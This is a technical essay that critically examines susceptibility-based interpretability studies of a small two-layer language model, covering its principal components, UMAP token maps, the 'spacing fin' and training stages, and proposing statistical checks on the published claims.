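The word segmentation label also does not explain these examples well. A slash is not part of a word, so the label does not predict that it should be positive in web addresses and negative in "saving/committing". The token "to" can count as a word ending in both of its uses, because the definition depends only on the characters in the token and what follows it. The token's predictability from context would be a better guide in both cases, since a slash often follows the domain name in a web address, but few words are followed by a slash and an alternative.

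However, these are selected cases from single heads, and Baker and colleagues claim only that some tokens behave this way. They do not report how much of PC1's variance lies between different tokens and how much between contexts of the same token, which would settle how far PC1 depends on token identity. Gordon and colleagues found many more tokens that their model separates by context, but they removed the uniform mode before looking for them, so their result concerns the other directions.

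### A term that all heads share

The formula for the estimates offers another reason why the heads might agree. Write φ for the excess loss when a head C varies, and d for the loss on xy relative to the average loss. Let ⟨ ⟩_C be an average over the draws in which only that head's weights vary, and ⟨ ⟩_full an average over the draws in which all the weights vary. The estimator that Baker and colleagues publish is then

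χ = −⟨φ d⟩_C + ⟨φ⟩_C ⟨d⟩_full.

An ordinary covariance over the head's own draws would have ⟨d⟩_C at the end in place of ⟨d⟩_full. Adding and subtracting ⟨φ⟩_C ⟨d⟩_C separates the two parts:

χ = −Cov_C[φ, d] + ⟨φ⟩_C ( ⟨d⟩_full − ⟨d⟩_C ).

This rearrangement and the results below that follow from it are simple algebra, but they appear in none of the papers. The first part is the covariance that the terms "expression" and "suppression" describe. The second part is the head's mean excess loss multiplied by the difference between the token's mean relative loss when the whole network varies and its mean relative loss when only the head varies.

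The second part follows from the definition, which requires the full average of d because the delta function that holds the other weights at their trained values is part of φ, not d. Upweighting xy changes which settings of the head are likely under the posterior, and also how likely the trained values of all the other weights are. The second part measures the latter change, which is more a property of the rest of the network than of the head.

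This could change the sign of an estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the toy calculation with four draws, token A had a susceptibility of −0.025, the head's mean excess loss was 0.25 and the token's mean relative loss was 0.3. Suppose the token's mean relative loss is 0.5 when the whole network varies. The second part is then 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.05, and the estimate becomes +0.025. The head now appears to suppress the token, although its own draws have not changed.

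The number ⟨d⟩_full depends on the token but not on the head, so each column of the matrix contains the same list of token values, multiplied by that head's mean excess loss. This factor is positive if disturbing the head makes predictions worse on average. If the shared list varies much more between tokens than the rest of each column does, all the columns will be nearly proportional to one another. Standardising removes the differences in scale, so PC1 will have nearly equal loadings, even if the heads' own covariances have little in common.

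Sampling error can have the same effect. As described, the method appears to use a single set of full-network chains for all the heads. Any error in ⟨d⟩_full for a token then enters every column with the same sign and adds to the apparent agreement. The ten fresh draws of tokens would not reveal such an error, because they reuse the same estimates.

Nobody has published the size of the shared term. It may not be negligible, because the full chains disturb about 3 million weights at once and a single head contains at most a sixteenth of them. The shared term might also produce the observed signs. A token like "ength", which the trained network predicts with confidence, could lose a lot of probability when noise disturbs the whole network, while a space may keep much of its probability because spaces are common. This explanation is a conjecture, and the very small correlation between susceptibility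 and loss is evidence against its simplest form.

The 2026 papers do not appear to have changed the formula. Gordon and colleagues list changes to the sampler, including a version of SGLD that rescales its steps for each weight, and refer readers to Baker and colleagues for the rest of the implementation. Wang and Murfet (2026), who use susceptibilities to choose training data in *Patterning*, give the same definition and also refer to the original paper for estimation details.

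Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities of Pythia-14M with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights, so that the draws no longer favoured settings with low loss. The share of PC1 rose from 71 to 87 per cent. They conclude that the ordinary draws reveal more of the differences between components. The result also implies that a dominant uniform mode does not require draws that favour low loss, since Gaussian noise produces an even stronger one. They designed the experiment for another purpose, and it does not isolate the shared term, because it changes how the weights are drawn but not how the averages are combined.

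Anyone who still has the draws could test this directly with little computation. Replacing ⟨d⟩_full with ⟨d⟩_C in the formula gives the ordinary covariance for each head, and PCA on the new matrix would show how much of the agreement remains. If PC1 still explained about 95 per cent of the variance in the small network, the agreement would come from the heads' own responses. If its share fell sharply, much of what looks like suppression by every head would be a property of the whole network, which the formula copies into all sixteen columns.

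## The second and third components: induction, word endings and brackets

PC1 describes what the heads have in common, so the later components must describe how they differ. When each layer is analysed separately, PC2 holds less than 2 per cent of the variance, but it is still the best evidence that PCA can recover a known mechanism, because it separates the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. It is harder to establish whether those heads respond to induction patterns as the label implies.

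### Induction patterns against word endings

Baker and colleagues report that induction patterns dominate the negative end of the PC2 scores and word endings dominate the positive end. The loadings are positive on the previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4) and current-token head (0:5) in layer 0 and on the induction heads (1:6 and 1:7) in layer 1. They are negative on the other eleven heads.

Multiplying scores by loadings gives four cases.

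| | Induction pattern (negative score) | Word ending (positive score) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of the induction circuit (positive loading) | Negative: expression | Positive: suppression |
| All other heads (negative loading) | Positive: suppression | Negative: expression |

Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit tends to express induction patterns while the remaining heads suppress them, and that the reverse holds for word endings. Gordon and colleagues later summarise the result as a coupling between a structure in the data and a structure in the model.

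The contrast is plausible because the network can predict the two kinds of token in different ways. A word ending such as "ength" completes a common sequence, which the multigram heads store. In the 2024 ablation study that classified the heads, Wang and colleagues found that head 0:0 helps to predict "ago" at the end of "Santiago" and "archipelago". The network cannot predict the v in an induction pattern uv this way, because v is by definition an uncommon successor of u, so it has to find the pair earlier in the text. PC2 may therefore contrast predictions from stored sequences with predictions from repetition.

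### The same split in four networks

The three other networks have different heads in these roles, and two of them have only one previous-token head and one induction head.

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Baker and colleagues report that in all four networks the heads with positive loadings on PC2 are those of the induction circuit. Wang and colleagues had identified these heads in 2024, before anyone had computed susceptibilities.

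A simple calculation, which is not in the papers, shows how unlikely this would be by chance. Eight heads can have 256 patterns of positive and negative signs, and all but two of these are mixed. The overall sign is arbitrary, so opposite patterns count as the same split, which leaves 127 mixed splits. If these were equally likely, PC2 would have a 1 in 127 chance of producing any given one. A stricter calculation fixes the number of heads on the positive side and gives the probability that a random choice would pick the right ones. For two layers in four networks, the probability of getting all of them right is about 1 in 120 billion.

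Real splits are not equally likely, because some heads resemble each other more than others in ways that need not involve induction. Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads by their refined local learning coefficient, which is nβ times a head's average excess loss under random changes to its weights. They tracked this coefficient through training, on both general text and code, and clustered the resulting curves. In layer 1, the two induction heads separated from the other six. In layer 0, the first split grouped 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 together, as PC2 does, but also included 0:0. A measurement that does not single out induction tokens therefore gives nearly the same division of the heads.

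All the columns share a list of token values, and the learning coefficient also determines how much of that list enters each head's estimates. Heads with different learning coefficients may therefore have different proportions of the list in their columns, which would appear in PCA as a contrast between groups of heads. The test proposed for PC1, replacing the shared average with each head's own, would also check this. Even if the shared list produced the split between heads, it would not by itself explain why induction patterns and word endings lie at opposite ends.

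The current-token head, 0:5, is the weakest part of the match. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues say they define the circuit to include this head, which makes the definition fit PC2. Their 2024 study gives little independent support for including it. In that study, they wrote that they did not fully understand its role, though it seems to help with several common sequences and perhaps with brackets. They also measured how strongly the second-layer heads read from what 0:5 writes. Around the time the induction heads form, it was the multigram heads whose connection to 0:5 rose dramatically, before falling again.

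In layer 0, the heads with positive loadings can be described equally well as those that attend to a fixed position, either the current token or the one before it. This description and "induction circuit" cover the same heads in each of the four networks, so we cannot use replication across seeds to decide which is right.

### Expression relative to the other heads

The loadings of PC1 are nearly equal, and those of PC2 are perpendicular to them, so the PC2 loadings must sum to nearly zero. Some will be positive and others negative, regardless of what the heads do. The opposite signs of the induction circuit and the other heads are therefore not a separate finding.

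The signs can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a type of token lowers the susceptibilities of the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, by 1 and has no effect on the six multigram heads in layer 1. The average change over the eight heads is −0.25. PC1 absorbs this average, leaving −0.75 for each induction head and +0.25 for each multigram head. The multigram heads now appear to suppress these tokens, although their susceptibilities did not change.

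PC2's contributions are also small. When the columns are standardised, a principal component typically contributes the square root of its share of the variance to a head's value, measured in standard deviations.

| | Typical contribution of PC1 | Typical contribution of PC2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 7 |
| Layer 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 16 |

Two imaginary tokens in layer 1, an induction pattern and a word ending, both score one standard deviation above the mean on PC1. On PC2, they lie two standard deviations from the mean in opposite directions. This example also simplifies the loadings of PC2 to 0.61 for each induction head and −0.20 for each multigram head.

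| Token | Heads | From PC1 | From PC2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction pattern | 1:6 and 1:7 | +1.00 | −0.22 | +0.78 |
| Induction pattern | 1:0 to 1:5 | +1.00 | +0.07 | +1.07 |
| Word ending | 1:6 and 1:7 | +1.00 | +0.22 | +1.22 |
| Word ending | 1:0 to 1:5 | +1.00 | −0.07 | +0.93 |

All four sums are positive, so by the sign rule every head suppresses both tokens, but the induction heads suppress the induction pattern less than the multigram heads do. An induction pattern with a low PC1 score could have a negative total in 1:6 and 1:7, but such cases are probably a minority. *Embryology of a Language Model* reports that word endings and induction patterns separate mostly among tokens with positive PC1 scores.

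The susceptibilities of induction patterns in patent texts are consistent with this interpretation. Baker and colleagues found that they shift upwards in the multigram heads and, by a smaller but still significant amount, in the induction head 1:6. If induction heads expressed induction patterns in the absolute sense, the values for 1:6 should have shifted downwards.

The choice of text may have affected this result. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that 1:6 is more involved than 1:7 in repetitions with punctuation and special characters, and that its learning coefficient is much higher on code. Patents are mostly prose, so they may contain few such repetitions. The same comparison on code would be a fairer test of whether 1:6 expresses induction patterns.

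### Do the multigram heads work against repetition?

Some heads in other models suppress repetition. Baker and colleagues cite earlier reports of "anti-induction" heads and of a head in GPT-2 small that inhibits copying. The multigram heads in the small network may therefore do the same, but two other measurements do not support this idea.

Baker and colleagues coloured the same passage of a legal opinion three times, by the susceptibilities of head 1:4, by the change in loss when they switched the head off, and by the network's original loss. Repeated pairs stand out clearly as positive susceptibilities, but the other two versions show no discernible induction pattern. If 1:4 made repeated pairs less likely, switching it off should have made them easier to predict. Later layers cannot have compensated for the missing head, as they sometimes do in larger models, because 1:4 is in the last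 layer.

Baker and colleagues present the comparison as an example of susceptibilities detecting something that ablation misses. They may be right, since ablation removes a head's whole output, while susceptibilities use small random changes to its weights. But ablation, the more direct method, still doesn't support the claim of suppression, and the comparison covers only one passage and one head.

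The other measurement is of each head's direct effect on the logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Multiplying a head's output weights by the weights that turn vectors back into tokens shows how each coordinate of the head's output affects each token's logit. If expression meant raising a token's logit directly, tokens with negative susceptibilities should tend to have positive weights in this product. Baker and colleagues found almost no relationship between the two in any of the sixteen heads, and the slope was positive in some heads and negative in others.

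This test is too crude to rule out direct suppression. Baker and colleagues averaged each token's susceptibilities over all its contexts, and the weights over all of a head's coordinates. But a positive weight lowers the logit whenever its coordinate is negative. And an induction head copies whichever token it attends to, so its effect on a particular token depends on the text. The result does show that these averages are not enough to infer expression and suppression from a head's output weights.

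### Both layers in one matrix

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues apply PCA to all sixteen heads at once, which changes PC2. Its loadings are broadly positive in layer 0 and negative in layer 1. They are highest on the previous-token and current-token heads within layer 0, and closest to positive on the induction heads within layer 1. The other three networks show the same pattern.

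The joint PC2 is thus largely a contrast between layers, which we would expect because heads in different layers are less correlated. The circuit is visible only in the order of the heads within each layer. This is a weaker result than in the separate analyses, where every head in the circuit had a positive loading and every other head had a negative one.

Taking the signs literally would now lead to a different conclusion. Induction patterns again have negative scores, so PC2 contributes negative values to the heads in layer 0, including multigram heads, and positive values to the heads in layer 1. The multigram heads in layer 0 would then express induction patterns, and the induction heads would slightly suppress these patterns if their loadings are negative like those of the rest of their layer. The network is the same in both analyses, but the contributions differ because PCA now measures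 each head against fifteen others instead of seven.

Wang and colleagues still conclude that the induction circuit expresses induction patterns and that the rest of the network tends to suppress them. The joint loadings better fit their more cautious statement that the circuit has a significant influence on this direction. The loadings also support the claim that, within each layer, induction patterns have lower susceptibilities in the circuit's heads than PC1 alone would predict from the other heads.

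### Position and common words

Induction patterns and word endings differ in other ways that could affect PC2, including their position in the text. Susceptibilities rise most steeply with position in heads 1:0 to 1:5, the layer 1 heads with negative loadings in the separate analysis. A token late in the text will therefore tend to have a lower PC2 score than an early one, even if it repeats nothing. Induction patterns tend to come late, so position alone would push them towards the negative end.

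However, PC2 grows when the induction heads form during training. This supports Baker and colleagues' suggestion that repeated pairs cause the rise in susceptibilities.

The definition of an induction pattern may also exaggerate the contrast. It excludes these frequent tokens: space, newline, comma, full stop, colon, "the", "to", "and", "by", "in", "a" and "be". If "to" follows the same unusual word twice, the second "to" does not count as an induction pattern, even though the network could predict it by copying. But it counts as a word ending when a separate space token follows it.

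This matters because some of the excluded words lie at the opposite end of PC2 from induction patterns. In their UMAP map, Wang and colleagues found "the", "to" and "and" along the edge that corresponds to positive PC2, and they note that induction patterns are more often content words. PC2 may therefore partly separate common function words from rarer content words. The scores of repeated function words would help to distinguish this explanation from induction. Scores towards the negative end, like those of other repetitions, would support the induction label, while scores close to those of other function words would mean that the label describes only part of what PC2 measures.

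### Brackets and the third component

PC3 differs more between the layers than PC1 and PC2 do, but right delimiters are prominent at its negative end in both layers. Baker and colleagues call it "bracket matching" because the five heads with positive loadings include all three heads that earlier work had linked to brackets (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5). Multiplying negative scores by positive loadings suggests that these heads express closing brackets, again relative to the other heads.

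The match is less impressive than the one for PC2. A random set of five of the sixteen heads would include all three bracket heads about once in 56 times. Baker and colleagues also chose the label after seeing the result, and they claim replication across the four networks only for PC2.

Some of the three heads are also better examples of bracket heads than others. In the 2024 study, Wang and colleagues found that brackets and similar pairs make up very different shares of the tokens that depend most on each head.

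| Head | Share of its most affected tokens that close a pair | Main specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1:5 | 98% | Brackets, quotation marks and other symbols |
| 1:3 | 43.2% | Pairs of words, such as "neither … nor" and "most … ever" |
| 0:7 | 23.4% | Similar tokens to 1:5, with more diffuse attention |

The evidence that 1:5 helps close brackets is strong. The loss on synthetic sentences with parentheses rose sharply when Wang and colleagues replaced the head's output with an average. For nested brackets, the loss also rose when they disrupted only the information that 1:5 receives from the multigram heads of layer 0. Closing nested brackets therefore seems to require heads in both layers, which would help explain why 0:7 is on the same side of PC3. But 1:3 mostly completes pairs of words, and words such as "nor" and "ever" are not right delimiters, so the scores of right delimiters on PC3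 provide little evidence about that part of its work.

Head 1:4 also has a positive loading, but Baker and colleagues say its role in PC3 is unclear. It specialises in set phrases with a gap, such as "prevent … from" and "keep … safe", and in patterns such as a web address, where "://" is followed later by another slash. Baker and colleagues suggest that some of these could count as generalised brackets, or that 1:4 may respond to other kinds of token at the ends of PC3.

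The idea of generalised brackets stretches the label "bracket" too far. Wang and colleagues had kept phrases like "prevent … from" separate from brackets, arguing that a bracket usually has to close, whereas the second part of such a phrase is often optional and depends on the verb. If any two tokens with a gap between them can count as a bracket, the label would cover much of what the multigram heads do.

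Individual tokens again show that expression is only relative. In biomedical abstracts, the token "%)", which closes a bracket around a percentage, has one of the largest positive susceptibilities for head 1:5. It is also among the most positive for 1:3 in grant applications. By the sign rule, 1:5 suppresses this closing bracket, even though ablating the head mainly harms the prediction of closing symbols. PC3 typically changes a head's value by about 0.03 standard deviations in layer 1 and 0.09 in layer 0, far less than PC1 does.

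Baker and colleagues say that PC3 seems "somewhat related" to the known bracket structure, though less clearly than PC2 is to the induction circuit. The overlap with the three heads suggests a connection, but it does not show that PC3 represents a mechanism for matching brackets.

### Numeric tokens in the fifth component

In the joint matrix, numeric tokens stand out only in PC5, which typically changes a head's value by about 0.05 standard deviations. The digits are easy to see in the UMAP plot in *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang et al.), where they form a continuous streak.

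Most tokens in that streak come from a single dataset of maths problems. PC5 may therefore reflect how the network handles maths problems more than how it handles digits in general. Comparing these digits with those in dates, prices and legal citations would help decide between these explanations. Because the matrix weights all datasets equally, PC5 might also look different in a representative sample of the Pile.

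No one has linked PC5 to particular heads. Heads 1:0 and 0:4 are candidates, since Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that 1:0 specialises partly in numbers and prices and that 0:4 is especially involved with dates. But *Embryology of a Language Model* gives head loadings only for the first three principal components, so "numeric" describes the tokens that PC5 separates, not a mechanism.

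## UMAP maps of the tokens and the runs of spaces they set apart

Groups of tokens that differ from the rest only in the minor principal components are easy to overlook, so Wang and colleagues also mapped the tokens with UMAP, which uses all sixteen susceptibilities at once. The maps showed a group that no one had been looking for, made up of whitespace tokens that follow other whitespace. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to count spaces. The group is probably real, but the evidence that the network counts spaces is much weaker.

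### How UMAP draws a map

UMAP builds a graph that links each token to its nearest neighbours, then computes a layout that tends to place linked tokens close together. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) justify the method with topology, but the computation is fairly simple.

For each token i, the program finds the k tokens whose rows of sixteen values are closest to its own, normally by straight-line distance. It gives each of these neighbours j a weight,

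w(i→j) = exp( −(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i ),

where d_ij is the distance between the two tokens and ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1. The program chooses σ_i separately for each token so that the k weights add up to log₂ k, which is about 5.5 for 45 neighbours.

Choosing σ_i this way removes differences in density between neighbourhoods. Suppose k is 3, and one token has neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 while another has them at 1, 2 and 3. Both tokens' neighbours get weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17, because σ is ten times larger for the second token.

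The weight from one token to another can differ from the weight in the opposite direction. UMAP combines the two weights, a and b, into one link of strength a + b − ab, so weights of 0.41 and 0.17 become a link of strength 0.51.

The layout starts from a rough arrangement calculated from the graph. The program then repeatedly pulls linked tokens together, more strongly for stronger links, and pushes each token away from a random sample of others. These forces weaken over time until the tokens settle. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly tokens can pack.

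### What the distances mean

A UMAP map most reliably shows which tokens have similar susceptibilities, because the links record only that. The distance between two remote groups means little, since few or no links connect them. The size of a group and the density of its points are also poor guides to the original data. McInnes and colleagues add that the axes have no specific meaning and that UMAP has no equivalent of loadings. They recommend PCA for interpreting the directions.

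McInnes and colleagues also warn that UMAP can find structure in noise, though the risk falls as the sample grows. The map also changes from run to run, because the program searches for neighbours approximately and chooses at random which tokens to push apart. In one test, they used a million cells with 17 measurements each, which is not far from the shape of the susceptibility matrix. Maps of 5 per cent of the cells agreed closely with the map of all of them. This suggests that the maps are fairly stable, but it doesn't rule out distortion.

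Wang and colleagues applied UMAP to the standardised matrix of 260,000 tokens and 16 heads, using 45 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1. Their figures show the resulting three-dimensional map from several sides. They also varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, which they reached by keeping one token in eight and using 1,000 neighbours. They dismissed anything that did not appear at every setting as spurious. Varying the minimum distance between 0 and 0.5 made little difference.

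A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows why UMAP can reveal directions that hold so little variance. In the standardised matrix, the typical spread of the tokens is 3.9 units along PC1, 0.65 along PC2 and only about 0.2 along each of PC4, PC5 and PC6. If the PC1 scores are normally distributed, about 2,700 tokens lie within 0.05 units along PC1 of a token in the middle of the range. UMAP uses only 45 neighbours per token, so its choice among those 2,700 depends mostly on the other fifteen directions. The local scaling then enlarges these small differences, along with any sampling noise in the small directions.

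### The map at the end of training

At the end of training, the tokens form a long, thin body, which Wang and colleagues call the "rainbow serpent" because they coloured it by token pattern. In their anatomical terms, PC1 runs along the body from the posterior (tail) end to the anterior (head) end, where scores are positive, and PC2 runs across it from the ventral (belly) side to the dorsal (back) side. The body is long because PC1 holds nearly all the variance.

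The patterns form bands and patches. Word endings make a stripe along the back, and induction patterns fill the belly from the middle of the body outwards. PC2 describes this contrast. UMAP did not use the labels, so the bands reflect similarities between the susceptibilities. The bands could arise because different but overlapping sets of heads handle each pattern, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or because the same heads respond with slightly different strengths.

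Within the bands, they point out five narrow streaks that run along the body:

| Streak | Tokens | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| A | ␣The, ␣This, ␣While and other capitalised words | After the end of a sentence |
| B | Numbers | Mostly maths problems |
| C | Tabs | Code and HTML |
| D | "the" | Along the back |
| E | "to" and "and" | Along the back |

The susceptibilities of "the", "to" and "and" are also similar to one another across the sixteen heads. Spaces come first along the back from the posterior end, followed by newlines and then these function words. Wang and colleagues remark that all three kinds are in some sense structural tokens, which organise a text more than they add content.

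The streaks are weaker evidence about context than they may seem. Three of them consist of only one or two tokens each, so token identity alone could produce them. Even the sentence-initial words do not require the network to detect the end of a sentence, because capitalized "␣The" seldom appears elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues also drew lines on the map to show the directions of PC1 and PC2, creating artificial points along each principal component and using UMAP to place them on the finished map. This procedure can mislead. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, a critique of how biologists use such maps, Chari and Pachter (2023) placed evenly spread points on a finished map of cells in the same way, and the points took on a false structure that resembled the cells. An artificial point far out along PC2 may likewise end up on the back of the body only because UMAP has to put it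 near some existing token. Colouring the real tokens by their PC1 and PC2 scores would show the two directions without this problem.

### The spacing fin

About 42,000 of the 260,000 tokens, or 16 per cent, are whitespace. Many are ordinary spaces after a word and lie in the back part of the body. Others come directly after more whitespace, as in the indentation of a line of code, and form a flat sheet that sticks out from the lower back. Wang and colleagues call this sheet the spacing fin. All four networks have one by the end of training.

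The fin is better evidence of sensitivity to context than the streaks are, because the same token can lie in the body or in the fin. A space after a word and a space after ten other spaces are the same token, and only the text before them differs.

Tokens tend to lie further out in the fin when more whitespace precedes them. Some on the rim follow hundreds of whitespace tokens, up to 665. Wang and Murfet later explained that the fin has two sides. The posterior side contains runs of spaces, which get shorter towards the body and join it where the single spaces lie. The anterior side contains runs of whitespace that end in a newline. These also get shorter towards the body, but they join it among the ordinary newlines.

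Wang and colleagues also calculated each head's average susceptibility for whitespace tokens preceded by at least 1 other whitespace token, at least 2, and so on up to 80. The averages change as this minimum rises. They come from the original susceptibilities, so this evidence for an effect of run length does not depend on UMAP.

However, they may make the effect look smoother than it is. Each average includes all the longer runs, so a single abrupt change would appear gradual. In the invented example below, a head responds only after at least 20 whitespace tokens.

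| Preceding whitespace tokens | Number of tokens | Response of each token | Average for this length and all longer ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 400 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 to 9 | 200 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 to 19 | 200 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 or more | 200 | 1 | 1.00 |

The last column rises steadily, although the head makes only one distinction. Separate averages for each length would avoid the problem.

The colours on the map also cannot show whether a run of 300 lies further out than a run of 60, because Wang and colleagues shaded every token with 50 or more preceding tokens black. Their scale is logarithmic, with half of the change in shade over the first six preceding tokens, and the colours show clearly that short runs lie nearer the body than long ones.

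#### Where the fin lies among the principal components

The fin merges with the main body in a plot of the first three principal components, so Wang and colleagues infer that the information separating it is in PC4 or later. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a picture, and they do not name the component. The fin could also curve through several directions, in which case no single principal component would contain it.

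The position of the fin's tokens along PC1 is also unclear. In the PCA plot they form the densest cluster of whitespace, which Wang and colleagues place at the centre of the anterior end, but on the UMAP map the fin extends from the lower back. Baker and colleagues' figures for code seem to fit the UMAP position better, since nearly all single spaces in code have negative susceptibilities in head 0:0 and many of those spaces are presumably indentation. The PC1 scores of the fin's tokens would show which position is right.

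### Does the network count spaces?

Wang and colleagues write that the network seems to develop a structure, possibly spread over many heads, for telling whitespace tokens apart and counting them. Their abstract is more definite and describes the fin as "dedicated to counting space tokens". But they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how the structure works and have no account of it comparable to that of the induction circuit.

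A network could produce an ordered fin without counting spaces. A previous-token head can detect that the last token was whitespace, which is enough to separate a space after a space from a space after a word. A head that attended evenly to the last twenty positions would pick up the share of whitespace among them. This share rises as a run gets longer, so it could order the tokens, at least up to a run length of twenty. Counting in the usual sense would let the network treat the seventh space in a run differently from the eighth, and the map gives no evidence of such precision.

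The length of a run is also closely tied to other properties of the text, and any of these could produce the order.

#### Predictability

A single space after a word is usually not followed by another, but a long run of spaces is likely to continue. Wang and colleagues report that the number of whitespace tokens falls roughly exponentially with the length of the preceding run. An exactly exponential fall would mean that the chance of another whitespace token is the same at every length, which cannot be true throughout the sample. Even if every run had a 90 per cent chance of continuing at each step, only about one in 10³⁰ would reach a length of 665. So in some files whitespace must be almost certain to continue, and a token that follows hundreds of spaces most likely comes from such a file.

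The fin may therefore arrange tokens by how much probability the network assigns to more whitespace. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between susceptibility and loss, but they looked at tokens of all kinds. Whitespace is a minority of the sample, and the fin differs from the body mainly in directions with very little variance, so the overall correlation could be close to zero even if predictability determined the order within the fin.

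#### Files and positions

Long runs of spaces are common in code and tables and rare in legal opinions, so run length partly identifies the type of document. The longest runs may come from only a few files. If the sample takes about one token in eight, spread evenly over each stretch of text, a single run of 665 tokens contributes about 80 rows to the matrix. The rim of the fin could therefore consist largely of neighbouring tokens from those few files.

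Such tokens would lie close together even if the network did nothing special with them. Their contexts are almost identical, so their losses rise and fall together as the weights vary. They also share the same 400 draws of the weights, so their sampling errors are similar.

The outer part of the fin may also differ from the inner part simply because its tokens come later. Susceptibilities tend to rise with position, and a token that follows 665 whitespace tokens must be at least the 666th in its stretch, while one that follows two can be almost anywhere.

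#### The tokeniser

The fin also depends on how the tokeniser splits whitespace. If a line begins with eight spaces and each is a separate token, the network has to make eight predictions, and the number of spaces so far helps it predict when the indentation will end. If the tokeniser stored all eight spaces as one token, the network would have only one prediction to make. Wang and colleagues agree that their tokeniser probably makes the fin more prominent. This limits how far the result applies to other models, but it is not evidence against the claim that this network counts spaces.

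#### A direct test

A better test would use invented text in which only the length of the run changes. For example, every line in a block of code could begin with exactly eight spaces. If the network counts spaces, it should give a high probability to another space after the seventh and a much lower probability after the eighth. Copying from earlier lines would not easily produce the same result, because an induction head that matches only the preceding token could not distinguish positions within a run of identical tokens.

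The test could also vary the starting position of the block while keeping the run length fixed. If the susceptibilities followed the run length rather than the position, that would rule out one of the main alternatives. Wang and Murfet have changed the fin by removing long runs of whitespace from the training data. This shows that the fin depends on those runs, but every explanation of the fin implies that, so the result doesn't help choose between them.

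### The criticism of UMAP and a check in sixteen dimensions

Chari and Pachter studied maps of single cells, each measured for thousands of genes. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction to two dimensions. The average Jaccard distance was above 0.7, which corresponds to keeping fewer than half of the neighbours. Groups of cells that were all close together could look like groups that were all far apart on the map. Changing the number of neighbours moved clusters, merged them and created or removed apparent paths between them. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data.

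They also built a program that arranges cells in the outline of an elephant, to illustrate how little the shape of a map may mean. By their measures, the elephant preserved the original distances about as well as UMAP did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion. They argued that the measures concerned only distances, which UMAP is not designed to preserve. UMAP kept more than 15 per cent of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, while the elephant kept less than 5 per cent. A cell's type could be predicted correctly from its neighbours on the UMAP map more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than 62 per cent for the elephant and for a two-dimensional PCA plot. So UMAP often replaces a neighbour with another cell of the same type. The result held in simulated data with known types.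 Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, provided that researchers then test them in the original data.

On this evidence, features like the bands of word endings and induction patterns are usually reliable in UMAP maps. The fin's exact outline, its length and where it joins the body are less reliable.

Wang and colleagues discuss Chari and Pachter's criticism and accept that UMAP distorts global structure and density. But they argue that their findings are large in scale and depend only on which tokens are near each other, both on the map and in the original space, so they are confident that the findings are not illusions.

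Their wide range of settings is a good answer to the complaint that clusters change with the number of neighbours. The other part of the reply assumes that neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the original data, which Chari and Pachter dispute. This assumption is more plausible here than for cell data, since reducing 16 dimensions to three loses much less than reducing thousands to two. But Wang and colleagues do not report how many neighbours the map preserves.

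A simple count would test whether the fin is a real group or a product of the layout. For every whitespace token that follows whitespace, one could find the 45 nearest neighbours using all sixteen susceptibilities and count how many also follow whitespace. The search should leave out tokens from the same document, because near-copies of a context will be neighbours anyway. If the share were far above the share of such tokens in the whole sample, the fin would be a real group. The same count would work for any other band or streak. Gordon and colleagues also looked for groups without a map, by running a clustering algorithm on the susceptibilities of Pythia-14M.

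The order within the fin needs a different test, such as a regression that predicts the number of preceding whitespace tokens from the sixteen susceptibilities, fitted on one set of documents and tested on another. To rule out other explanations, the test should compare tokens from the same dataset, at similar positions and with similar losses. If the susceptibilities still predicted run length, for runs of 60 as well as runs of 6, the fin would be much stronger evidence that the network keeps track of how many spaces it has read.

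## How the structure forms during training

PC2 grows when the induction circuit forms, as expected if PC2 reflects that circuit. The timing is useful evidence because researchers had dated the circuit's formation before anyone computed susceptibilities. However, other parts of the network change over the same steps, and principal components and UMAP maps from different checkpoints are hard to compare.

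### Five stages of training

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training run into stages using the local learning coefficient, which they computed for the whole network instead of for each head. The coefficient is low when many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so it measures the network's complexity. They smoothed the coefficient's curve over training, placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, and then looked for changes in the network's predictions and attention patterns.

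| Stage | Steps | Main change | Words that became easier to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Common pairs of tokens | te·ll, ab·out |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Longer common sequences, and use of position in the text | L·in·ux, P·y·th·on |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form | D·urs·ley, after its first appearance (LM3 and LM4 together) |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form | As for LM3 |
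| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | None identified | – |

The stage boundaries depend on several choices, including how much to smooth the curve and how flat it must be to count as level. Even so, the first four stages appeared in all five training runs that Hoogland and colleagues examined. The fifth stage, which covers about two-thirds of training, split further in three of the runs. They found no significant change during this stage with their measures, but they do not claim that nothing important happens in it.

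The local learning coefficient falls during LM3, so the network becomes simpler by this measure just as the previous-token heads begin to form. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible, but they have no full explanation.

### The matrix from step 900 to step 49,900

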